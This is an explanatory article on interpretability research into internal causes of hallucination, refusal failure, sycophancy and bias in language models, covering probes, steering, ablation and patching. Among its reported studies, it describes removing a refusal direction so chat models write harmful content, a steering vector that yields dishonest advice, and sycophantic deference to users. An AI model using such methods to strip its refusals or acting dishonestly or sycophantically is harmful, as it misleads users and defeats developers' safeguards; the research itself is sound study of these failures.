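# Can hallucination, bias, refusal failure and sycophancy be traced to disruptions inside a language model?

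## The four failures and what an internal cause would be

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, one short piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next piece across a very large body of writing, then to follow instructions and turn down harmful requests. Four recognisable failures of the resulting chat models are hallucination, social bias, refusal failure and sycophancy.

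A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported but presented as if it were known. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma-2-9B, an open model (one whose internal numbers anyone can download). They asked it for the technical term for a solid figure with five flat faces, and it correctly answered "pentahedron". When they asked again and added an instruction to be factual and precise, it answered "pentagon", which is a flat shape.

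A model shows social bias when its answer or decision depends on a person's group membership where it should not. For example, it might receive two job applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and recommend only the man.

Refusal failure is compliance with a harmful request that developers trained the model to decline. Llama-3 8B Instruct, an open chat model, refuses to write a defamatory article about a US president's heroin addiction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) changed the model's internal state as it ran, and it wrote the article.

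Sycophancy is deferring to a user's opinion or wishes at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. For example, a model names Canberra when asked plainly for the capital of Australia, but agrees when a user writes that the capital is surely Sydney.

These names describe behaviour and leave open what happens inside the model. It makes sense to look for a cause there because the inside is unusually easy to inspect. An experimenter can record every intermediate number, change any of them and run the model again. Each failure may have its own cause, in which case fixing sycophancy would not affect hallucination. One fault may instead produce several failures. Or an internal explanation may not be worth seeking, because we could predict the failures just as well from the prompt and the training. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue for distinct causes in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization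 of Large Language Models*, using evidence from Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

A disruption is a measurable difference between a model's internal states in failed responses and those in comparable successful ones, proposed as the cause of the failure. The responses need to be comparable because internal states also vary with topic. The two pentahedron prompts are versions of the same question, so a difference between their internal states may be related to the mistake. If the failed answers were all about obscure geography and the successful ones all about famous films, the states would differ for reasons unrelated to the failure.

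### How a model turns text into an answer

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

A layer does its work in two steps. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working at the end of "The Colosseum is in" gives each position up to that point a score and brings over a mix of their contents, weighted by the scores. Then a feedforward network processes each position separately. Its units, called neurons, each respond to some pattern in the vector and, when active, add a fixed vector of their own, scaled by how active they are. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these methods, write the update in a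 form that amounts to

new stream = old stream + attention output + feedforward output.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, usually one with a high score, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Because the layers only add to the stream, a researcher can split the final result into the contributions of individual heads and neurons. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out some computation.

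An activation made up of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers often find that a property such as harmfulness varies along a line in that space, which they call a direction. They have not settled how many properties work this way. *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations* (Golechha and Dao, 2024) cites work that found features with no linear form.

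Single neurons are poor units of analysis because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to avoid this problem. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few parts from a large dictionary. These parts, called sparse features, are often easier to interpret than neurons, but their sum only approximates the original activation. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The rebuilt activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, where 1 would mean that they pointed in exactly the same direction.

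### Four kinds of disruption

**The needed information is missing.** Nothing in the model links the question to the right answer, and the model produces something plausible instead. To identify such cases, Simhi and colleagues took a model's most likely answer to a question and five more answers sampled with some randomness. They counted the knowledge as absent if the right answer never appeared and as present if it appeared all six times. This method infers knowledge from outputs, but the difference it identifies is real. Across Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a prompt asking for factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge, and at most 3.2% of the errors that came from lacking it.

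**The model selects the wrong information.** In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models a text that sets KEY1 to "apple" and later KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and then asks for KEY1. A model makes what they call a gating error if it offers no candidate value, for instance by producing punctuation, and a binding error if it offers "banana". In models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, binding errors made up 65% to 100% of the failures on this task, depending on the model and the amount of filler. Often the model gave the more recent value.

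**The right information is present but unused.** Karim and colleagues then examined the model's internal state at the moment of a binding error. In Qwen2.5-3B, with 256 tokens of filler, a simple classifier could recover the correct value from the last layer 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. They describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The available information is how much the internal state reveals about the correct value, and the used information is how much the model's answer reveals about it. The ratio of used to available information falls towards zero when the internal state contains the correct value but the answer does not reflect it.

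So one mistake can be both a wrong selection and an unused right answer. If the model had lost "apple" altogether by the time it said "banana", the selection would still be wrong, but there would be no right answer left to use. The pentagon error also looks like unused knowledge, because the model answered correctly under a different prompt, but nobody read the right answer from its internal state while it was getting the question wrong.

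**A control step fails.** Some part of the computation has to determine whether the model complies, declines or agrees, and this step can go wrong even when the model has the facts right. Arditi and colleagues asked Gemma 7B IT for three benefits of yoga and got a sensible list. When they added a single vector to its activations, the model declined, with the explanation that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". A refusal failure would be the opposite error, in which the model complies when it should decline.

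The four kinds of disruption do not match the four failures one to one. A model could agree with the user who is sure that Sydney is Australia's capital for several reasons. It may have "Canberra" in its internal state and not use it, or a step that settles on agreement may override an otherwise sound answer. It may also link Australia only weakly to any capital, so that the user's claim decides the answer, which is hardly a malfunction. If a single label covers several causes, comparing all sycophantic answers with all independent ones will average over those causes, and the resulting "signature" may not fit any of the cases well.

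### Reading and changing internal states

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Probes are usually linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a learned weight and add up the results. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failed response above a random successful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A good score on new examples shows that the activations contain information correlated with the property. This is enough to flag likely failures, but far from enough to show what causes them.

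A difference-in-means direction can be computed without a classifier. Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They did this for every layer and for each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, then kept the direction that worked best on separate validation prompts. The method takes little compute and often works, but the direction captures every consistent difference between the sets, including wording and subject. This is a problem when the harmful instructions come from attack benchmarks and the harmless ones from a general collection, because the two sets then differ in more than harm.

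Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one from them. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the activation be h = (2, 1) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The amount of v in h is the dot product v·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding 3v to h gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the amount of v from 2 to 5.

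If the model's behaviour then changes, the direction can influence it. This doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour by that route, and even a strong effect can stay unexplained. Golechha and Dao added a "dishonesty" direction at one layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct and got dishonest advice on all 20 of their test questions. They then checked whether the direction just made dishonest-sounding words more likely. When they converted it straight into token scores, it did favour "fake" and "secret", but each had a probability under 1%, and it also favoured unrelated tokens such as "ango" and "rub". They also found that steering only the first word of the reply was not enough to produce the dishonest advice.

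Ablation removes a component or a direction to see what behaviour is lost. For a direction of length 1 the formula is

h' = h − (v·h)v.

With the same numbers, (v·h)v = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), so h' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of v with the new activation is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The same operation also turns the steered activation (3.8, 3.4) into (0.8, −0.6). Any two activations that differ only along v become identical, so no later layer can use the result to distinguish them.

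Arditi and colleagues applied directional ablation at every layer and token position in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. This is stronger evidence than steering provides, because it shows that ordinary refusals depend on something that lies along v. But zero is not a neutral value. If harmless prompts normally sit at 1.5 along v, then ablation puts the model in a state that neither harmless nor harmful prompts would produce. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection and reports that directional ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense, which an experimenter who counts only refusals could score as a success.

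Researchers can also ablate a whole head or neuron by setting its output to zero or to its average. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that other components sometimes take over the lost work. In one study it cites, these backups made up about 70% of the missing effect. A small drop after ablation may therefore mean that the ablated part matters little or that other components compensated for its loss.

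Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output shifts toward that of the first run. Heimersheim and Nanda's example uses "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which should lead to "Paris". The experimenter stores the activations from the Louvre sentence, then runs the Colosseum sentence with one component's output replaced by the stored version. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark. Patching is more precise than ablation, which disrupts everything the component was doing, because the swap doesn't change what the two sentences share, such as being in English and being about places. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead find where the model represents the language.

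Copying an activation from a successful run into a failed one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right behaviour, and copying from a failed run into a successful one tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose the right answer requires two heads to work together. Restoring only one of them then has no effect, and a researcher who tries only that will conclude that neither matters, although breaking either would spoil the answer. If either head can produce the right answer alone, restoring one fixes the answer, but breaking one does not spoil it. By running swaps in both directions, a researcher can start to estimate mediation, the share of an effect that passes through a given internal quantity.

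A patching result applies only to the difference between the prompts compared, and only to similar prompts. Good prompt pairs are easy to write for sycophancy (the same question with and without the user's opinion) and for social bias (the same application with a different name). They are harder to write for refusal, because it is difficult to make a harmful request harmless without changing much else.

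### Why a good probe score is not enough

A probe can score well because the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worked with ELMo, an older language model, and probes that label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag.

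A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe could learn arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised the larger probe's selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

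*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this design for giving each word a single fixed tag, when in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. It also argues that a task best solved by pure memorisation is an odd comparison for one that depends on context. The right choice of control depends on what the probe could exploit.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more tailored control on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from the model's written reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning recover it more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The control shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. The real probes still did better, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284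 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. A hallucination probe needs the same kind of control for how obscure the question is, and a refusal probe needs one for the question's topic.

Passing such a test shows that the activations carry the property, but not that the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) examined this difference in *Amnesic Probing*, using BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe on BERT's last layer could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. They then removed every direction that a linear probe could use for this, and BERT's word-prediction accuracy barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. The last layer carried the information, but BERT wasn't using it at that stage to predict words. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information in the same way cut accuracy from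 94.1% to 12.3%. This meant removing 585 directions, which might have damaged the model whatever information they carried, so they also tried removing 585 random directions. That reduced accuracy to 56.5%, so a good part of the damage came from the number of directions removed, and the rest from the information in them.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) divides the procedure into four checks: the model contains the information, removing the information lowers performance, removing it lowers performance more than removing the same amount of random information does, and restoring it brings performance close to its original level.

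Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gap in a more recent model. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a probe for truthfulness. They ranked the model's sparse features twice, by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing those that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6% and removing random features flipped 1%.

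The 27% is not very surprising, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their effect on the answer. The 6% is more interesting because it suggests that features can matter a good deal to the probe while having only a little effect on the model. The gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The flips also did not make the model honest. In a run of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, regardless of the facts.

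This matters for the "present but unused" diagnosis. Karim and colleagues' 74% result shows that "apple" was still decodable when the model said "banana", but not that the model had any working way to use that trace in its answer. The state at the end of a text may hold faint copies of many earlier words.

### Behavioural explanations and double dissociation

A behavioural explanation accounts for a failure by inputs, outputs and training incentives, without reference to internal states. Such explanations can be precise. When Simhi and colleagues put three question-and-answer pairs with wrong answers before a trivia question, Gemma erred on 15.9% of the questions it otherwise answered reliably, against 4.0% with an instruction to be factual. The explanation that mistakes in the prompt lead to more mistakes covers this result, and users can learn from it what to avoid.

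*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) measures honesty this way. The experimenter decides in advance whether the information will be available, for example by asking for a value that a supplied document does not contain, and then scores whether the reply is appropriate to that condition. The measure does not describe the model's inner workings.

The KEY1 errors also have a behavioural explanation, in which the model errs because the correct value is far from the question and it tends to answer with more recent values. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 trials right, but it got 399 right when Karim and colleagues restated the correct value near the question. An internal explanation has to add something to this. It might predict which of two similar prompts will fail when the wording gives no clue, or lead to an intervention that changes one failure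 without affecting the others.

Such interventions would produce what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which intervention A changes failure 1 but not failure 2, and intervention B does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs the production of speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs its comprehension. The Broca's area result alone would be weak evidence that the two abilities are separate, because comprehension might simply be easier than production and survive any moderate injury. When damage to Wernicke's area has the opposite effect, a difference in difficulty alone can't explain both results.

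Removing selected neurons from a language model can impair one ability while leaving others largely intact. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such ablations in six models. Removing neurons selected for language tasks cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models made grammatical mistakes but reasoned much as before. Removing neurons selected for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences, though this last observation comes from reading the outputs rather than scoring them.

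For the four failures, the equivalent would be one intervention that reduces sycophancy without changing hallucination, and another that reduces hallucination without changing sycophancy. Both would have to keep the output fluent and have a larger effect than random interventions of the same size. Finding a different direction for each failure would not be enough. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for different types of refusal, yet removing a single direction, computed from a mixture of all 11 sets of refusal prompts, suppressed refusal of all types.

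Even a clean double dissociation does not prove that two functions depend on separate modules, a limit brain researchers have argued over for decades. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a body of work in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks that have no separate modules. Two of a language model's failures could likewise respond to different interventions because they depend on the same components to different degrees, and the repairs would still work.

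## Hallucination: what the model knows and when it declines to answer

A chat model can avoid hallucinating by producing the right fact or by declining to answer, so when it hallucinates, both have failed. Much of the research on internal causes therefore examines what happens between a name in the question and the first word of the reply. Studies of several models suggest roughly the following sequence. Early layers assemble the name from its tokens, and the activations there indicate whether it is familiar. The model tends to decline by default, but a familiar name suppresses that tendency. Attention heads retrieve the requested fact, and the last layers turn it into words. Some of these processes run in parallel, and any of them can fail.

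### How a name registers as familiar

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for sparse features that track whether a model has facts about the entity named in a question. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for several attributes of each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

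They then recorded the activations at the last token of each name, where early attention heads gather the name's earlier parts. Each sparse feature got a score:

score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active.

A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85 (0.90 − 0.05). To avoid features that only pick out famous films, for example, they scored each feature separately on the four types of name and kept the one with the highest minimum score. They found a feature for unknown names by reversing the subtraction. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Features that separate the two groups well appear in the middle layers, and scores level off after about layer 9.

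These features may track how often a name appears in the training text more than what the model has learned about it. The two usually go together, and the scoring doesn't separate them. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were more active on these songs, but this test doesn't separate the two explanations either, because a new song title is both unfamiliar and unknown to the model. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a familiar name that the model gets wrong. In Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering with the entity features still affects that answer.

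The features influence behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which declined some of them and made up answers to others. When they added the unknown-name direction to the model's activations, it declined almost all of them. Adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when they added the known-name direction.

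The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so these results show what the directions can do when pushed very hard. A second experiment is better evidence about normal operation because it amounts to ablation. The researchers edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and the model declined to answer far less often. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

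They had found these features in the base model, which developers had not yet trained to decline anything. Chat training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to a new behaviour, declining to answer. The signal has much less effect on what the model reports about itself. When they asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted the answer only slightly.

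### The default to decline

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the next step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's feedforward networks, made of 30 million interpretable features, so they could map how features influence one another and lead to the first word of the reply to a given prompt. The substitute only approximates the real model, so they tested the resulting hypotheses by changing the same features in Claude itself.

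When Claude continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". The first stage of training teaches this kind of guessing, because the name of a sport nearly always follows such words. Some researchers argue that grading in later training and testing also rewards guessing. But when a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

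In the second case, features related to sports still pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards an apology. The "can't answer" features get much of their input from features that are active in almost any exchange between a user and an assistant, so they are on by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude replies "Basketball".

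Activating the known-answer features made Claude invent a sport for Batkin, as expected if this account is right. Claude seemed to choose the sport at random and sometimes answered chess. Inhibiting the same features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

The account also describes one way a hallucination can start. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Several of the known-answer features were active in the Karpathy prompt, though less so than for Michael Jordan, and none were active in the Batson prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these features strongly enough in the Karpathy prompt,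 Claude declined there too. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress Claude's default of declining, although Claude had no reliable answer.

This is the clearest case of a hallucination with an internal cause, but it is only one case. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present the successes. The circuit they describe is also incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have an interesting effect. Other routes to the same decision probably exist.

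### How familiarity affects recall

A familiar name lets the model attempt an answer, but the model still has to retrieve the fact. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Ferrando and colleagues found attention heads in the later layers that copy attributes from the last token of the name to the end of the question, where the model picks its next word. They identified these heads by patching activations from prompts about known names into prompts about unknown ones.

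These heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention to a name even when it was known, and adding the known-name direction increased it. Random vectors of the same length served as the comparison. The effect on attention was subtler in the 9B model. A model that wrongly represents a name as unknown may therefore be both more likely to decline and less able to retrieve the fact if it does answer.

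### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

The Karpathy answer came from ignorance, or at least from Claude having no confident answer. The pentagon answer in the previous section came from a model that could answer the question correctly. Simhi and colleagues label the first kind HK− and the second HK+. They use their six-answer test for knowledge to detect ignorance. An error counts as HK+ if the model got all six answers right but then answered incorrectly under an altered prompt. They exclude questions with one to five right answers, which probably include most of the hard cases.

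The experiment used four kinds of altered prompt. The first asks for factual answers, and the second is written as a request for help from an invented persona. The third, which contains a few spelling mistakes, describes a weak student called Bob taking a test that he only needs to pass. The fourth places other questions with wrong answers before the real question. Across Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the models erred on 4% to 24% of the questions that they could reliably answer.

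Different models got different questions wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of questions as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The sets of questions that two models could reliably answer had an overlap of about 0.8 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.6 on Natural Questions, which comes from real search queries. Among the questions both models knew, the overlap in HK+ errors (wrong answers despite knowing the right one) was only 0.1 to 0.36. Which known facts a model gets wrong therefore depends on something particular to that model, and question difficulty alone is a poor explanation.

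The balance between missing knowledge and failed recall seems to change with scale. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95% to 98% of the facts in its test. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when answering directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason in writing first. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. Less popular facts were harder to recall, and difficulty also depended on the direction of the question, such as whether it asked for a book's author or an author's book. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-5's activations, so what it encodes must have been inferred from its answers. Even so, the result makes missing knowledge a less likely explanation for factual errors in large models than in small ones.

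One might expect a model that makes such an error to be unsure at the time. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested this by adding a third condition to the HK+ label, which is that the model's certainty in its wrong answer exceeds a threshold. They measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between that probability and the runner-up's
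- semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups

The threshold was the value that put the fewest wrong answers above it and the fewest right answers below it.

Between 10% and 40% of the HK+ errors were above the threshold. In Mistral-7B, about 20% of them had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9, so instruction tuning seems to make confidence a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. Gemma-2-27B's errors had about the same certainty as Gemma-2-9B's, or slightly higher.

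These confident errors were also fairly stable. Simhi and colleagues compared the errors from the prompt about Bob with those from a new prompt in which a child asks for help with a school project. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by probability, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. The comparison used only outputs, so it doesn't show which internal step failed. But the overlap makes random noise an unlikely explanation, and the results show that a system that declines only when the model is unsure will miss these errors.

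*HACK* (2025) uses the same distinction in a general scheme that sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the knowledge and whether it is certain. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose that a model might ignore information it has because a strong association from training favours a different answer. For example, if a prompt states that a company has moved from Paris to Lyon, the model might still place it in Paris because it strongly associates the company with Paris.

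### Wrong answers in the middle layers

The last layers can also change the outcome. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) studied 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on questions they answer correctly, and found that many of the models favour the wrong answer partway through their layers.

The test uses pairs of contexts that differ in one respect, such as whether a statement contains "not", and that call for opposite answers. Converting a layer's state directly into token scores gives a margin, which is the score of one answer minus the score of the other. The measure for each layer is

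difference = margin in context A − margin in context B.

Taking the difference cancels any general preference for one of the two words. Suppose the first answer is right in context A and the second in context B. At the last layer, the margins in A and B might be 4 and −3, so the difference is 7 and both answers are correct. Margins of 1 and 3 in a middle layer would give a difference of −2, which has the wrong sign. Deng calls this a wrong-dip.

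Middle layers may represent information differently from the last layer, which would make this direct reading misleading. So Deng also copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and checked which answer the model favoured. In Llama-3-8B, the effect nearly disappeared with this method, falling from 0.72 on the direct reading to 0.023. The effect persisted in the larger Qwen2.5 models, where instruction-tuned versions with 3 billion parameters or more had bigger dips than their base versions.

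If later layers correct these errors, weakening those layers should bring the errors back. Deng removed the contributions of the last 15% of layers in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on the negation pairs fell only from 98% to 95%, but 11% of answers flipped in the third of pairs with the largest dips, compared with none in the third with the smallest. On pairs that test who did what to whom, 29.3% of answers flipped in the third with the largest dips and 3.4% in the third with the smallest.

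Removing or compressing late layers mostly broke answers that had large dips. Storing all the model's weights at lower precision broke answers regardless of dip size, and the model's final confidence predicted those failures better than the dips did. A correct answer can therefore be fragile in at least two ways that can't be distinguished by reading it.

Deng also found failures at the point where a model turns its preference into a reply. On 96 pairs of short everyday scenarios, Llama-3-8B got 54% right when scored on the A or B choice extracted from its written answer, and 85% when scored by comparing the probabilities of the full answer phrases. For some of these questions, the model favoured the right option but gave the wrong reply.

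It is uncertain how much of this applies to hallucination, because the tests supply the relevant information in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recall any facts. The work also comes from a single researcher, and most of the experiments used one random seed. It shows that late correction happens in some models, and it would be reasonable to look for it in factual recall, but it doesn't show that factual hallucinations occur because the correction failed.

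### Reading errors from activations

If hallucinations have internal causes, a probe should be able to detect them. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes did much better when they read the tokens that determine whether the answer is correct. Earlier detectors usually read the last token of the reply. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the tokens that determine correctness are those of "Hartford".

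Orgad and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets. The table gives AUROC scores for the instruction-tuned versions on three of them. The output-based measures use token probabilities or the model's response when asked whether its answer is true. In WinoBias, the model must identify which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about stereotyped occupations. They count any error as a hallucination, including some that others would call social bias.

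| Model and task | Best of six output-based measures | Probe on last token | Probe on answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, WinoBias | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

On factual questions, the probe's advantage over the best output-based measure was 10 points for Mistral but only 4 for Llama. Much of what it detects there may be ordinary uncertainty, which the output probabilities already reveal.

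The test of generalisation supports this. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tried it on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, though they also counted a score below 0.5 as success in reverse, which is generous. These scores are weak evidence for a general signal of truthfulness, because the probes' advantage mostly disappeared when the scores of the best measure based on output probabilities were subtracted. It remained mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as datasets that all test recall of facts or all test common sense. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one.

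To test which kinds of error the probe could identify, they also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. The probe predicted from the activations when a model would give many different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. It was much worse at identifying questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, so these persistent errors are hard to identify from the activations as well as from the outputs.

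In a further experiment, Orgad and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some types of question, including ones where the model was usually wrong. They take this as evidence that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones once the model has written both. The right answer may still have been absent from the activations that produced the wrong one, just as a person may recognise a name on a list after failing to recall it.

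Simhi and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could use a model's activations to sort answers into correct, HK− and HK+. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The classifier reached 60% to 70% when the prompt contained wrong answers and about 50% with the milder prompts, so the three cases differ inside the model, but not sharply. Classifiers could also predict HK+ errors from activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Obscure questions are a less likely explanation for this result than for most similar ones, because the model could reliably answer every question in that comparison. Detectors trained on a generic collection of true and false answers did no better than chance at predicting these errors.

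Developers have since moved on to longer texts, where a single reply may contain dozens of claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applies probes to individual entities in a reply and compares them with several uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this work and notes that one advantage of probes is lower computation, because they don't need the repeated samples that semantic entropy does. The review also describes evidence that models encode whether a question is answerable but still invent answers to unanswerable ones.

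*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct clearly beat two simple uncertainty measures across several datasets. One was token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. But entropy's AUROC in one comparison was 0.51, hardly better than guessing, so it is a weak baseline. Output-based methods are also improving. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) argues that averaging entropy over a reply loses useful information. Its detector instead compares the whole distribution of token entropies with that of known good replies, and needs no access to internal states.

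There is therefore good evidence for preferring probes to uncertainty measures in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on material similar to the training data. The case is weak for new domains, where Orgad and colleagues' transfer results count against it. It is unresolved for much larger models, and only the developer can test it on closed models.

### One failure or several

Hallucination seems to have several internal causes. In the Karpathy case, a familiar name suppressed Claude's tendency to decline when it had no reliable answer. In the HK+ cases, the model had the answer, so it was right to attempt one, and the fault came later. An instruction to be factual corrects many HK+ errors but almost no HK− errors, in which the model lacks the answer.

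However, the steps are not fully independent. In Gemma 2 2B, a single unknown-name direction affects both whether the model declines and how much it attends to the name when retrieving a fact. Research on "H-Neurons" also describes a small set of neurons that predicts hallucinations across settings. Shared parts like these could allow one disruption to cause more than one type of error.

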